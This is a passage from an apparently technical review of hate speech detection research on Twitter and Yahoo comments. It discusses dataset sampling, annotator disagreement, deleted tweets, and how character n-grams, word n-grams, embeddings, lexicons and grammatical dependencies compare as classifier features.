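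The workers also tended to label racist and homophobic terms as hateful but words that demean women as only offensive, so a sexist tweet that counted as hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's corpus could be labelled only offensive in this one. Some labels were probably mistakes. For example, the majority labelled as hateful a tweet asking why nobody boycotted a sports team whose name is a slur. Davidson and colleagues suspected that workers had skimmed such tweets and reacted to single words.

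Researchers can improve a search by pruning the lexicon. ElSherief and colleagues started with about 740 English terms from Hatebase, including "pancake", and had experts go through the list five times to remove terms with common harmless uses. The search still returned tweets that condemned other people for using slurs. They therefore scored the tweets for toxicity with Perspective, an automatic tool developed at Google, and kept only high-scoring tweets that mentioned another user and contained a word such as "you". Crowd workers judged 97.8% of a sample of the remaining tweets to be hate speech.

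That is far better than 5%, but the method selects abuse that Perspective can detect, so a new classifier trained on it would learn little about the hate speech that Perspective misses. The mix of targets was also uneven. Only 13 of the original terms concerned gender, but they produced nearly half of the 28,318 tweets, which shows that a few common words can dominate a keyword sample even when the list is long.

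### A mostly random sample

Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, relied less on slurs. In spring 2017 they collected 32 million tweets from a stream of 1% of Twitter's traffic, and removed spam, plain retweets and non-English tweets. They then selected 80,000 tweets for labelling, seven-eighths of them at random. The rest came from a "boosted" sample of tweets that had a strongly negative sentiment score and contained at least one term from Hatebase or a dictionary of swear words.

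Much of the abuse came from the boosted sample. Founta and colleagues compared 10,000 boosted tweets with 10,000 random ones. Tweets labelled abusive or hateful made up almost half of the total, and the random tweets contributed only about four percentage points of that.

The mixed sample captured some hate speech that a keyword search would miss. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that the corpus had about 10 hateful tweets without a known hate word for every 100 with one. This ratio probably understates the share of hate speech without such words, because the boosted tweets all contained an offensive term.

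Founta and colleagues also tested their labels before using them. In the first trials, workers chose among seven labels and often confused "offensive", "abusive" and "aggressive". The researchers merged these three into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying", partly because it implies repeated behaviour, which a single tweet can't show. This left "abusive", "hateful", "spam" and "normal". Five workers judged each tweet, and at least four of them agreed on 56% of the tweets.

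The released version is larger, with 99,999 tweets, of which 4,965 are hateful, according to *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets* (2020). That study compared the labels of very similar tweets in all three corpora, and the results suggested that Founta and colleagues' labels were the least consistent. One possible reason is that many of the workers who labelled the tweets were unfamiliar with American slang and slurs. The tweets were in English, but 48% of the workers came from Venezuela and fewer than 10% from the United States.

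### How much the labels depend on the labeller

Readers cannot check for such effects in most datasets. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets gave no information about who the annotators were.

Annotators' expertise affects how they label tweets. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared crowd workers with feminist and anti-racist activists, whom he treated as experts, and found that the crowd workers were more likely to label a tweet as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that amateurs are often unreliable at recognising abuse. The activists' labels are better informed but not neutral, because activists have their own views about what counts as hateful.

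Showing annotators a definition of hateful conduct did not consistently improve their agreement in a small experiment in Germany. Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, used hashtags to collect German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked 56 people to judge 20 of them. They showed Twitter's definition to 25 participants and no definition to the other 31. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the groups and questions, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Krippendorff recommends a minimum of 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. The researchers themselves, who knew the literature, had reached only 0.38 on the larger collection.

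The definition did influence opinions about moderation. Participants who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group. Those who saw it also almost always gave the same answer to "is this hate speech?" and "should Twitter ban it?", which suggests that they adjusted their views to fit the definition while still disagreeing about which tweets met it.

Better training improves agreement between annotators only to a limited extent. Tonneau and colleagues recruited native speakers with annotation experience, gave them detailed rules and inserted examples with known labels to check their attention. Anyone who mislabelled one had to redo the whole batch. Even so, kappa for labelling tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral was only 0.50 overall, and 0.42 for the main English sample.

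Much of the disagreement among annotators is about whether a post is hateful or offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three agreed that the post was harmful and differed only on whether it was hateful or offensive.

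HateXplain also records which words each worker highlighted as the reason for a label, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether the workers had misread the posts. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these borderline posts, at least half of the words that either worker highlighted were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This overlap is better explained by workers applying different standards than by carelessness, although three labels per post are too few to rule out mistakes.

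A majority vote gives a post with a 2–1 split the same label as one on which everybody agreed, so the classifier's training labels contain no trace of these disputes. In HateXplain, a neural network trained on majority labels labelled 80% of the unanimous posts correctly but only 58% of the disputed ones. The second figure is hard to interpret as a measure of error, because the network gave many of the disputed posts the same label as one of the annotators.

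### Disappearing tweets

Because of Twitter's terms of service, many researchers publish only the ID number and label of each tweet, as Waseem and Hovy did. Anyone who wants the text has to request it from Twitter, which returns only the tweets that still exist. In May 2017, Klubička and Fernández could retrieve 16,172 of the 16,907 tweets in the public version of Waseem and Hovy's corpus. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that only 10,370 were still available.

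The racist tweets lost the largest share, with only 12 of 1,970 remaining. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 1,920 of the missing tweets. Few users had written the racist tweets, so a few suspensions removed nearly all of them and left the corpus useless for studying racism. *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off* (2026) reported retrieving 9,523 tweets from a corpus of about 16,000, which is probably the same one.

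Founta and colleagues' corpus has also lost abusive tweets faster than harmless ones. *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?* (2021) reports that about half of the corpus was still available, including 38% of the abusive and hateful tweets and 55% of the rest. The share of abusive and hateful tweets in the corpus therefore fell from 32% to 25%. Two teams that use the corpus in different years may train and test on different data, so a difference between their scores may be unrelated to their classifiers. Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, found that datasets on sensitive subjects generally lose more tweets than others. When he tried to replicate an influential study of violent tweets using the tweets that were still available, he got significantly different results.

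Since 2023, cost has been a further obstacle. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) had requested the first 10,000 tweets of a database of 11 million when Twitter changed its access policy and made the rest prohibitively expensive. Publishing the text of tweets avoids both this cost and the loss of data through deletions. *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019) released anonymised tweets instead of ID numbers because deletions had made part of Waseem and Hovy's corpus unavailable. This keeps the data intact for later researchers, but it also preserves tweets that users may since have deleted.

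## Which words and character strings predict the label?

### Words against character strings

Waseem and Hovy built their corpus partly to find out which features predict the labels. They trained one logistic regression model on word n-grams and another on character n-grams of up to four characters, taking the n-grams from each tweet and its author's profile description. They scored both models with ten-fold cross-validation.

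| Features | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word n-grams | 64.39 | 71.93 | 64.58 |
| Character n-grams | 72.87 | 77.75 | 73.89 |

Character strings scored 9.3 F1 points higher than words. Waseem and Hovy found almost the same gap (69.86 against 60.42) in the earlier tests they used to choose their features. In each row, the F1 is lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall, so the figures are probably averages over the three classes.

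The profile descriptions give reason to be cautious about both scores. Only nine users sent the racist tweets, and ordinary cross-validation spreads each user's tweets across the folds. A classifier that learned a phrase from a racist user's profile in training could therefore recognise that user's tweets in the test fold.

### Why character strings help

One reason character strings can help predict the label is that a classifier that counts them can still use the unchanged parts of a word when a writer alters its spelling. For example, replacing the second "o" in "chocolate" with a zero gives "choc0late", which still contains "choc" and "late". The table counts each different string once.

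| Length of string | In "chocolate" | Also in "choc0late" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 (c, h, o, l, a, t, e) |
| 2 | 8 | 6 (ch, ho, oc, la, at, te) |
| 3 | 7 | 4 (cho, hoc, lat, ate) |
| 4 | 6 | 2 (choc, late) |
| Whole word | 1 | 0 |

Of the 28 short strings, 19 survive the change, so most of what the classifier has learned about "chocolate" still counts.

Short words are harder to recognize when a writer changes a letter. A word of L letters contains L − n + 1 strings of length n, and changing one letter well inside the word alters n of them. Changing the middle letter of a five-letter word alters every string of three or four letters. Only single letters and two pairs remain unchanged, and those also occur in hundreds of unrelated words.

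Strings can also include spaces. *Feature extraction*, a guide to the programming library scikit-learn, describes an option that adds a space at each end of a word before splitting it into strings. The classifier can then distinguish the word "art" from the middle of "party". With this option, "words" and the misspelling "wprds" together contain eight different two-character strings, four of which appear in both.

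Waseem and Hovy gave a different reason for their result, that character features are much less sparse than word features. A tweet of 50 characters has about ten words but up to 194 strings of one to four characters. Each string also appears in more tweets than a typical word does. For example, "musl" occurs in "Muslim", "Muslims" and "#Muslims", which a word-based classifier may treat as three separate items. A character-based classifier therefore learns the weight for "musl" from more examples. This matters more in languages whose words take many endings. *Ben-Misandry* (2026), a study of hatred of men in Bengali comments, uses strings of three to five characters for this reason.

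In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, sparse data probably explains the advantage of character strings over words better than disguised insults do. Recovering disguised insults should mainly raise recall, but precision rose more (8.5 points, against 5.8 for recall). The strings with the highest weights also come from correctly spelled words, and none contains a digit or a symbol.

### What the classifier learned from the corpus

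To find the most influential strings, Waseem and Hovy added up each one's weight over the ten folds. They published the top 20 for sexism and the top 20 for racism. Grouped by the word that each string most likely came from, the two lists look like this:

| Class | Likely source | Strings in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | "Sexist" | 9 |
| Sexism | A gendered slur | 5 |
| Sexism | Words for women, such as "girl" | 4 |
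| Sexism | "Kat", a cooking show contestant | 2 |
| Racism | "Islam" | 14 |
| Racism | "Muslim" | 5 |
| Racism | The letter "e" | 1 |

The word "Islam" contains 14 different strings of one to four letters, and all of them are on the list. Each one raises a tweet's score for "racist", whatever the tweet says about the religion. "Island" contains ten of the 14. Other strings in that word, such as "land", can lower the score, but only if they appeared often enough in harmless training tweets.

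The letter "e" may predict the racism label because it reflects tweet length. Tweets labelled racist averaged 60 characters without spaces, compared with 48 for those labelled neither racist nor sexist, and longer tweets contain more of every common letter.

"Sexist" is also an odd predictor of sexism, because people who complain about sexism use the word too. The most frequent words in the sexist tweets include "not", "call" and "#notsexist", which suggests that many writers denied being sexist before making a sexist remark. The name "Kat" is useful only for tweets about one series of *My Kitchen Rules*, and the same three letters appear in "skating".

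Waseem and Hovy noticed part of the problem when they observed that people cannot discuss Islam without the words most frequent in the racist tweets, but can discuss women's issues without most of the words frequent in the sexist ones. They described the racist features as normal terms used for a hostile purpose, but the classifier's weights reflect only the terms. For racism, the classifier mostly learned what a handful of hostile users wrote about. It could still score well because the test tweets came from the same search and often from the same people.

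Character strings from the gendered slur are more likely to help predict the label in other datasets, although many people use the word without meaning to attack women.

### One collection of Yahoo comments, three studies

Three teams at Yahoo worked on the same 951,736 comments from Yahoo Finance, so their methods can be compared directly. Moderators and other sources had marked 56,280 of them as unacceptable. *Hate Speech Detection with Comment Embeddings* (Djuric, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) calls these marked comments hate speech, while later work calls them abusive, a category that also includes profanity and personal insults. The results therefore concern offensive language at least as much as hate speech.

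Djuric and colleagues wanted to replace the bag of words, which gave every comment a list of 304,427 mostly empty positions. They used embeddings, which are short lists of numbers that a program learns from unlabelled text. Each word and each comment got a vector of 200 numbers. The program adjusted these vectors so that it could predict a word w from the words around it and the comment d it belonged to:

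P(w | context, d) = exp(v · u_w) / Σ exp(v · u_k)

Here v is the average of the comment's vector and the vectors of the surrounding words, u_w is a second vector for the word w, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. Comments that use similar words in similar surroundings get similar vectors, and so do alternative spellings of a word. For example, the nearest neighbours of one misspelled swear word included other versions of it, so embeddings are another way to handle spelling variation.

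Djuric and colleagues then trained logistic regression on the comment vectors. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The embeddings reached 0.801, slightly above the 0.789 of a bag of words with plain counts. With TF-IDF weighting, the bag of words fell to 0.693, possibly because TF-IDF gives large values to rare words, and a vocabulary of this size must contain many names and typing errors.

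But the bag of words in this experiment was a weak baseline, because Djuric and colleagues had removed common words and special characters before training. This discarded evidence such as "you", "they" and the symbols people use to disguise insults. Nobata, Tetreault and colleagues (2016), in *Abusive Language Detection in Online User Content*, cleaned the text only lightly and added word pairs. Mehdad and Tetreault (2016), in *Do Characters Abuse More Than Words?*, used runs of up to five words or five characters. Both teams got much better results from n-grams.

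| Features | Study | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, TF-IDF | Djuric and colleagues | 0.69 |
| Bag of words, counts | Djuric and colleagues | 0.79 |
| Comment embeddings | Djuric and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Comment embeddings | Nobata and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Word n-grams | Nobata and colleagues | 0.85 |
| Character n-grams | Nobata and colleagues | 0.90 |
| All features | Nobata and colleagues | 0.91 |
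| Word n-grams | Mehdad and Tetreault | 0.89 |
| Character n-grams | Mehdad and Tetreault | 0.92 |

Every row uses the same comments, so differences in text preparation, n-grams and model must explain why embeddings won in 2015 and lost in 2016.

Mehdad and Tetreault's main classifier combined two of the methods described earlier. For each string f, it calculated a log-ratio, as naive Bayes does:

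r(f) = log (average count of f in abusive comments / average count of f in clean comments)

It then gave these ratios to a linear support vector machine as the values of the strings that were present. The classifier's F1 was 77 with character strings and 70 with words. Precision was nearly equal (83 and 84), but recall was 72 with character strings and 60 with words, a difference of about 6,800 abusive comments detected. Higher recall at similar precision is what one would expect if the advantage came from disguised spellings. When Mehdad and Tetreault read the comments on which the classifiers disagreed, they found that character strings did best on irregular spellings, such as mixtures of letters and digits. All the methods failed on some of the same comments, usually because the offensive word was rare or the abuse was subtle.

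Mehdad and Tetreault repeated the comparison with neural language models, which estimate how probable a text is. They trained one model on abusive comments and another on clean ones, then gave each new comment the label of whichever model assigned it the higher probability. Characters again did better than words, with an F1 of 68 against 65. But the size of the lead depends on the model. Logistic regression on word n-grams had an F1 of 73, only four points below the support vector machine with character strings. Their highest F1, 79, came from combining features from several models.

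The labels in this collection may also favour n-grams. According to Mehdad and Tetreault, they came from in-house raters, users who reported comments, and automatic detectors of abusive patterns. A classifier trained on the detectors' decisions partly relearns their rules, and character strings can easily capture rules based on character patterns.

### Which kinds of features are strongest?

Nobata and colleagues also ran a wider comparison on two other collections, from Yahoo Finance and Yahoo News. They trained the same type of regression model on one kind of feature at a time and then on everything together, using 80% of the comments for training and 20% for testing. These are the F1 scores:

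| Features | Finance | News |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon, any match counts as abuse | 0.539 | 0.522 |
| Lexicon with learned weights | 0.656 | 0.669 |
| Surface and style measures | 0.558 | 0.601 |
| Averaged word embeddings, trained on Yahoo comments | 0.653 | 0.698 |
| Comment embeddings | 0.680 | 0.758 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.689 | 0.748 |
| Word n-grams | 0.722 | 0.740 |
| Character n-grams | 0.726 | 0.769 |
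| All features | 0.795 | 0.817 |

The surface and style measures included comment length and counts of capital letters, punctuation marks, web addresses and polite words. They capture something of how a person writes but little of the content, so it isn't surprising that they did poorly alone. Averaging the embeddings of a comment's words worked less well than learning a vector for the whole comment, probably because averaging discards word order and gives little weight to one vicious word among twenty ordinary ones.

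Using all the features instead of character strings alone raised the score by 6.9 points on Finance and 4.8 on News, but by only 0.9 points (from 0.774 to 0.783) on the collection of 951,736 comments. Nobata and colleagues did not explain this difference. They also never tested the full set with one kind of feature removed, which would have shown which kinds produced the larger gains.

### Lists of slurs as features

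The first two rows of that table compare two ways to use a lexicon. A program can flag every comment that contains a listed word, or it can treat each listed word as a feature and learn its weight. On the 951,736 comments, flagging every match gave a precision of 0.519 and a recall of 0.557. Learning the weights raised precision to 0.662 and left recall almost unchanged at 0.540. False alarms fell from about 29,000 comments to about 15,500, presumably because the model learned that some listed words are usually harmless.

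Weights cannot help with words that are missing from the list, and more than 40% of the abusive comments went undetected by both versions. The simple list's precision would also be lower in a test of hate speech, because at Yahoo a comment that was merely profane counted as a correct match. Hatebase was one of the list's sources, and most tweets with a Hatebase term are not hateful.

Schmidt and Wiegand cite a study of Instagram by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. Most annotators in that study saw no hate speech in 48% of the posts and comment threads, even though these reportedly contained a lot of profanity.

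Combined with other features, a list can still supply information that n-grams lack about slurs that are rare or missing in the training data. Suppose a training set contains 60 different listed slurs, and 40 of them occur only once. If the designers add a single feature that counts the listed slurs in a post, much as Razavi and colleagues did with their dictionary, all 60 contribute to its weight. That weight also applies to listed slurs that never occurred in training. Other features can reduce the score when the surrounding words are friendly.

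The argument for using word lists is stronger than the direct evidence that they help. Nobata and colleagues included a count of listed words in their full model but did not test the model without it.

Word lists and learned weights both go out of date as people invent new insults. Nobata and colleagues tested this on a year of Yahoo comments, split chronologically into slices of 20,000. On the last slice, a model trained on all the preceding slices scored about five F1 points higher than a model trained on a larger but older collection.

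### When more features do not help

Adding features made little difference on a smaller collection of tweets. In *Detecting Hate Speech in Social Media*, Malmasi and Zampieri (2017) used a version of Davidson and colleagues' data with 14,509 tweets, of which 2,399 were hateful, 4,836 were offensive and 7,274 were neither. They trained a linear support vector machine on one type of n-gram at a time, with ten-fold cross-validation. The score for word clusters comes from their follow-up, *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech* (2018).

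| Features | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always answer "neither") | 50.1 |
| Character strings of length 2 | 73.6 |
| Character strings of length 4 | 78.0 |
| Character strings of length 8 | 75.8 |
| Single words | 77.5 |
| Word pairs | 73.8 |
| Runs of three words | 67.4 |
| Word clusters | 75.0 |
| All features combined | 77.5 |

Strings of four characters did best, which is consistent with the example of "choc0late", where "choc" and "late" remain intact. Pairs of letters survive most spelling changes but occur in too many unrelated words, and strings of eight characters are specific but rare. Sequences of three words are also usually too rare to be useful.

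A program produced the word clusters by sorting the words in 56 million unlabelled tweets into 1,000 groups. Schmidt and Wiegand expected such clusters to be especially useful with small datasets, because evidence about the other words in a cluster can be applied to a rare one. These clusters reflected grammar more than meaning. One contained "females", "dudes" and several plural profanities, and others mixed plural insults with "iphones" and "diamonds".

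All the features together, 5.5 million in total, did no better than single words. Malmasi and Zampieri also tried combining the 16 separate classifiers instead of their features. Voting gave 76.5% and averaging their probabilities gave 77.6%, both below the best single classifier. Voting works best when the classifiers make different mistakes, but seven of these 16 used character strings, and all of them drew on the same few words in each tweet.

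Stacking raised accuracy to 79.8% but made detection of hate speech worse. In this method, a further classifier takes the scores of the other 16 as features and learns how much weight to give each. According to the published counts, the four-character classifier found 1,050 of the 2,399 hateful tweets, a recall of 44%, and had an F1 of 0.48 on that class. The stacked classifier had a recall of 36% and an F1 of 0.45. Its overall accuracy was higher because it did better on the other tweets, which are five times as numerous.

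Most misclassified hateful tweets were labelled offensive. The four-character classifier labelled 1,113 hateful tweets offensive and 236 harmless. The weights of the word-based classifier help explain this, because obscene words ranked high for both classes. The main difference was that the hate class had more names and slurs for ethnic and social groups. One spelling of a racial slur was the second strongest single word for hate speech, while a spelling with a different ending was among the top 20 for offensive language. For harmless tweets, the strongest word pairs included "and should", "version of" and "of those", which are unrelated to hate and probably indicate conventional sentences.

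When Malmasi and Zampieri reviewed the misclassified tweets, they often agreed with the classifier rather than the annotators. In other cases the classifier was wrong. For example, it classified a tweet telling a girl that she belonged "6 feet under" as harmless.

Robinson, Zhang and Tepper (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection on Twitter*, tested on seven Twitter datasets whether removing features helps, as it should if the extra ones are mostly noise. They started with the kinds of features that Davidson and colleagues had used, including word n-grams, part-of-speech n-grams, readability scores and hashtag counts. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty discarded about 95% or more of the features, and a support vector machine used the rest. On all seven datasets, the selection kept n-grams of words and parts of speech but no readability scores or counts of hashtags or mentions.

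Robinson and colleagues measured micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each tweet has one label. On Waseem and Hovy's corpus, it rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Always answering "neither" would score about 0.68, so the gain is large compared with the original features' improvement over that baseline. On most of the other datasets, the gain was between one and five points. The seven tests are also not fully independent, because five of the datasets consist of or overlap with tweets that Waseem and his colleagues had labelled.

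These results seem to contradict Nobata and colleagues, who got their best scores by combining all their features. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference, because a model can learn reliable weights for far more features from hundreds of thousands of comments than from 15,000 tweets. The kinds of features also differed. Malmasi and Zampieri mostly added longer or looser combinations of the same words, while Nobata and colleagues added grammatical features and embeddings.

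### How large is the advantage of character strings?

In each of these comparisons, the best character strings beat the best word features, by margins ranging from 0.4 points on Nobata and colleagues' Finance comments to 9.3 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. The scores are not all on the same scale. Waseem and Hovy's F1 seems to be an average over classes, which would give the small racist class a lot of influence, while Malmasi and Zampieri's half-point lead is in accuracy, which depends mostly on the common classes.

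Mehdad and Tetreault suggested that character strings have an advantage where moderators remove offensive words, because people then have a reason to disguise them, and that words and character strings might do equally well in communities with little moderation. This is plausible, but it does not explain why character strings led words by 0.4 points on Yahoo Finance and 2.9 on Yahoo News, since the same company moderated both. Nobata and colleagues thought the Finance comments were noisier, which should have favoured character strings there.

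Dataset size does not explain the range either. Waseem and Hovy had 16,914 tweets and Malmasi and Zampieri had 14,509, yet their results are at opposite ends of the range.

The distinction the classifier has to make may be more important. In Waseem and Hovy's corpus, the labels depend heavily on the subject of the tweet, and a string such as "isla" matches every form of a subject word, including hashtags. In Malmasi and Zampieri's data, the hard part is separating hateful from offensive tweets, and two spellings of one slur can point to different classes. Character strings make such spellings look alike, which is a disadvantage when the difference matters. Testing this explanation would require running identical features and models on both corpora.

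A classifier can use both words and character strings. *Baszta* (2026), a study of Polish safety classifiers, trained a logistic regression model on single words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters. The model trained in seconds on an ordinary processor and scored 0.868 on data similar to its training set, about four points below a fine-tuned neural network.

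## Do grammar, sentiment and world knowledge add to word features?

Word features can miss hateful posts such as "Send them home", which contains no slur and uses only words that are common in harmless posts. To catch such posts, researchers added information about a sentence's grammar, its emotional tone, and the people and things it mentions. Few of them ran an ablation, the clearest test of whether an addition helps, which removes one kind of feature and measures how much the score falls.

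### What a parser makes of "Send them all back home"

In *Cyber Hate Speech on Twitter*, Burnap and Williams (2015) used grammatical relations between words, called typed dependencies, as features. The Stanford parser returned five of them for the sentence "Send them all back home".

| Typed dependency | Meaning |
|---|---|
| root(ROOT-0, Send-1) | "Send" is the main word |
| nsubj(home-5, them-2) | "them" is the subject of "home" |
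| det(home-5, all-3) | "all" is a determiner of "home", like "the" in "the home" |
| amod(home-5, back-4) | "back" is an adjective describing "home" |
| xcomp(Send-1, home-5) | "home" completes the meaning of "Send" |

Burnap and Williams were most interested in the relation between "them" and "home". They saw it as a sign of othering, language that sets "them" apart from "us", because the writer wants to send a group away to what he considers its real home. They read "all" as extending the demand to the whole group.

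A grammatical relation can link words that are far apart. The three-word sequence "send them home" does not occur in "send them all back home", but a feature linking "them" to "home" could match both. The feature would also match a report about hospital patients that said "the doctors sent them home", because it contains no information about who "them" refers to.

The method depends on the parser, which makes mistakes even in this short example. It should have attached "all" to "them" and treated "back" as an adverb. In *The Enemy Among Us*, Alorainy, Burnap and colleagues (2019) parsed a similar sentence beginning "send them all home", and their parse made "them" the object of "send". A classifier would treat the two results as unrelated features, although both sentences make the same demand.

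The position numbers may cause a further problem. The features that Burnap and Williams list as typical of hate still include them, as in amod(people-7, black-6). If the classifier used the features in this form, it treated "black people" as a different feature whenever the phrase moved by one word.

### Tweets after the Woolwich murder

Islamist extremists murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London, on 22 May 2013. Burnap and Williams collected 450,000 tweets containing "woolwich" over the next two weeks and sampled 2,000. At least four CrowdFlower workers judged whether each tweet was offensive or antagonistic about race, ethnicity or religion. They removed tweets with less than 75% agreement so, like Spertus, Burnap and Williams tested their classifier without the posts that people found hardest to judge. Of the 1,901 remaining tweets, 222 were hateful.

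They compared word n-grams, a list of hateful terms from an online database of racial slurs, and typed dependencies. They also tried a reduced set of dependencies, chosen because they were most typical of the hateful tweets in a 10% sample. They trained a Bayesian logistic regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a support vector machine, then combined them in a voted ensemble that used the prediction with the highest probability. These are the results for the support vector machine:

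| Features | Hateful tweets found (of 222) | False alarms | F1, hate class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 153 | 38 | 0.74 |
| Hateful terms | 147 | 19 | 0.76 |
| Words and hateful terms | 144 | 50 | 0.69 |
| All dependencies | 54 | 48 | 0.33 |
| Selected dependencies | 37 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Selected dependencies and hateful terms | 152 | 19 | 0.77 |
| Words, selected dependencies and hateful terms | 131 | 18 | 0.70 |

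The ensemble had the same best result, finding 152 hateful tweets, missing 70 and raising 19 false alarms. The classifier's F1 on hateful tweets was 0.77. Its often-quoted F1 of 0.95 averages both classes, weighted by size, and 88% of the tweets are harmless. A program that flagged nothing would score about 0.83 on that measure.

Adding grammar to the hateful terms raised F1 from 0.76 to 0.77 and cut the number of missed hateful tweets from 75 to 70, which Burnap and Williams describe as a 7% reduction. They estimate that the full collection contained 49,500 hateful tweets and that the improvement would detect over 3,000 more of them. But the 7% is a share of the missed tweets. The five extra tweets are only 2.3% of the 222 hateful tweets in the labelled sample, which would be about 1,100 tweets in the full collection.

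The paper's conclusion presents the gain as an improvement over the bag of words. The table does not support this, because the classifier using word features found 153 hateful tweets, one more than the best classifier. The classifier with grammar had half as many false alarms as the one using word features, but so did the one with hateful terms alone. There is also little sign that adding grammar helped find much hate speech that could not be found from words.

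Even the five tweets are uncertain, because some of them may be among the roughly 22 hateful tweets in the 10% sample that Burnap and Williams used to select features. They write that they did not test on this sample, but their published counts add up to all 222 hateful tweets and all 1,679 others, so they seem to have included it.

Repeated tweets may have raised all the scores. When Burnap and Williams later removed retweets to study how hate spreads, the collection shrank from 450,000 tweets to 210,807. If the labelled sample also contained retweets, cross-validation could have put copies of the same tweet in both the training and test data.

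The list of hateful terms in the table had a surprisingly high precision of 0.89, far above that of Davidson and colleagues' Hatebase terms. The main reason is probably that people discussing a terrorist murder seldom use ethnic slurs as friendly greetings, so a slur is much stronger evidence of hate speech here than in everyday conversation.

### Race, sexual orientation and disability

Burnap and Williams (2016), in *Us and them*, repeated the experiment with tweets about three other events. These were Barack Obama's re-election in 2012 (race), the opening of the London Paralympics that year (disability), and Jason Collins's announcement in 2013 that he was gay (sexual orientation). Collins was the first active athlete in a major American professional team sport to make such an announcement. They again labelled about 2,000 tweets per event and trained a support vector machine. Each cell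 gives the number of hateful tweets found, followed by the number of false alarms.

| Features | Race (70 hateful) | Sexual orientation (183 hateful) | Disability (51 hateful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 38, 15 | 76, 67 | 31, 1 |
| Hateful terms | 37, 3 | 18, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Words and hateful terms | 50, 13 | 78, 60 | 31, 4 |
| Dependencies | 20, 3 | 41, 2 | 31, 1 |
| Dependencies and hateful terms | 41, 4 | 49, 2 | 31, 1 |
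| All three | 46, 7 | 64, 25 | 31, 1 |

Comparing the third row with the last shows the effect of grammar most clearly. For race, adding dependencies removed six false alarms but missed four more hateful tweets, and F1 stayed at 0.75. For sexual orientation, it removed 35 false alarms but missed 14 more hateful tweets, and F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.47. In both cases, the classifier flagged fewer tweets as hateful. Raising the threshold might have had the same effect, but Burnap and Williams did not test this.

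Dependencies look more useful when the baseline is hateful terms. Adding them to that baseline found four more tweets about race and 31 more about sexual orientation. Adding words instead found 13 and 60 more, but with more false alarms.

For disability, every feature set that included words or dependencies found 31 of the 51 hateful tweets, while the list of hateful terms found none. Many of the hateful tweets mocked the athletes, and perhaps the 31 were mostly copies of a few jokes, which would have the same words and grammar.

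The 2016 article repeats the Woolwich results for comparison, but it gives an F1 of 0.77 for all three kinds of features together, while the 2015 article gives 0.70. The 2016 result may be a copying error, because it is identical in every detail to the result for dependencies and hateful terms without words. Readers of the 2016 article therefore can't see that adding words to those two had made the classifier worse.

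Only some of the highest-weighted dependencies are examples of othering. For sexual orientation they included "the closet" and "absolute disgrace", for race "white people" and "is destroying", and for disability "really drunk". Burnap and Williams acknowledge that interpreting them is somewhat subjective. Many of these phrases seem to reflect what people happened to say about a particular event, much as "Kat" reflected one cooking contest in Waseem and Hovy's corpus.

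### Training on one kind of hate and testing on another

Burnap and Williams also tested each model on the other two sets of tweets. This table gives the number of hateful tweets each one found:

| Training tweets | Race (70) | Sexual orientation (183) | Disability (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45 | 18 | 0 |
| Sexual orientation | 20 | 67 | 0 |
| Disability | 0 | 0 | 31 |

In four of the six transfers, the model found no hateful tweets. The models raised at most two false alarms on an unfamiliar set, so they failed by flagging almost nothing. The two exceptions were the transfers between race and sexual orientation. Collins is black as well as gay, and Burnap and Williams suggest that some of the abuse he received was racist. The model trained on race found 18 of the hateful tweets about Collins without a false alarm. The hateful terms alone had also found 18 without a false alarm, so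 both may have recognised the same slurs.

This result fits Warner and Hirschberg's view that each kind of hatred needs its own model. However, both the targets and the events differed. A model trained on jokes about the Paralympics might also fail on abuse of disabled people in an argument about welfare payments. Researchers would need tweets about the same group from several events to separate the two explanations.

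Burnap and Williams then trained a single model on all three sets while keeping a separate label for each kind of hate. Compared with separate models using the same features, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.51 for sexual orientation but fell from 0.75 to 0.71 for race and from 0.75 to 0.73 for disability. Shared training seems to help where the abuse overlaps and slightly reduce performance elsewhere, although with so few hateful tweets these differences could easily be due to chance.

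### Othering as embeddings

Alorainy and colleagues built features for othering. They started from "two-sided pronouns", meaning a word for the writer's own group, such as "we", and a word for outsiders, such as "them", in the same tweet. In Burnap and Williams's four datasets, they found such pairs in 17.6% of the hateful tweets and only 0.9% of the others. If a rule flagged every tweet with a pair, about 60% of the tweets it flagged in those datasets would be hateful, which is far better than chance. But the rule would miss more than four-fifths of the hateful tweets.

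They therefore added more information to the pronouns:

1. They parsed hateful tweets that contained two-sided pronouns and kept six of the parser's 51 types of relation, including subjects, objects and determiners.
2. They added the tweet's nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.
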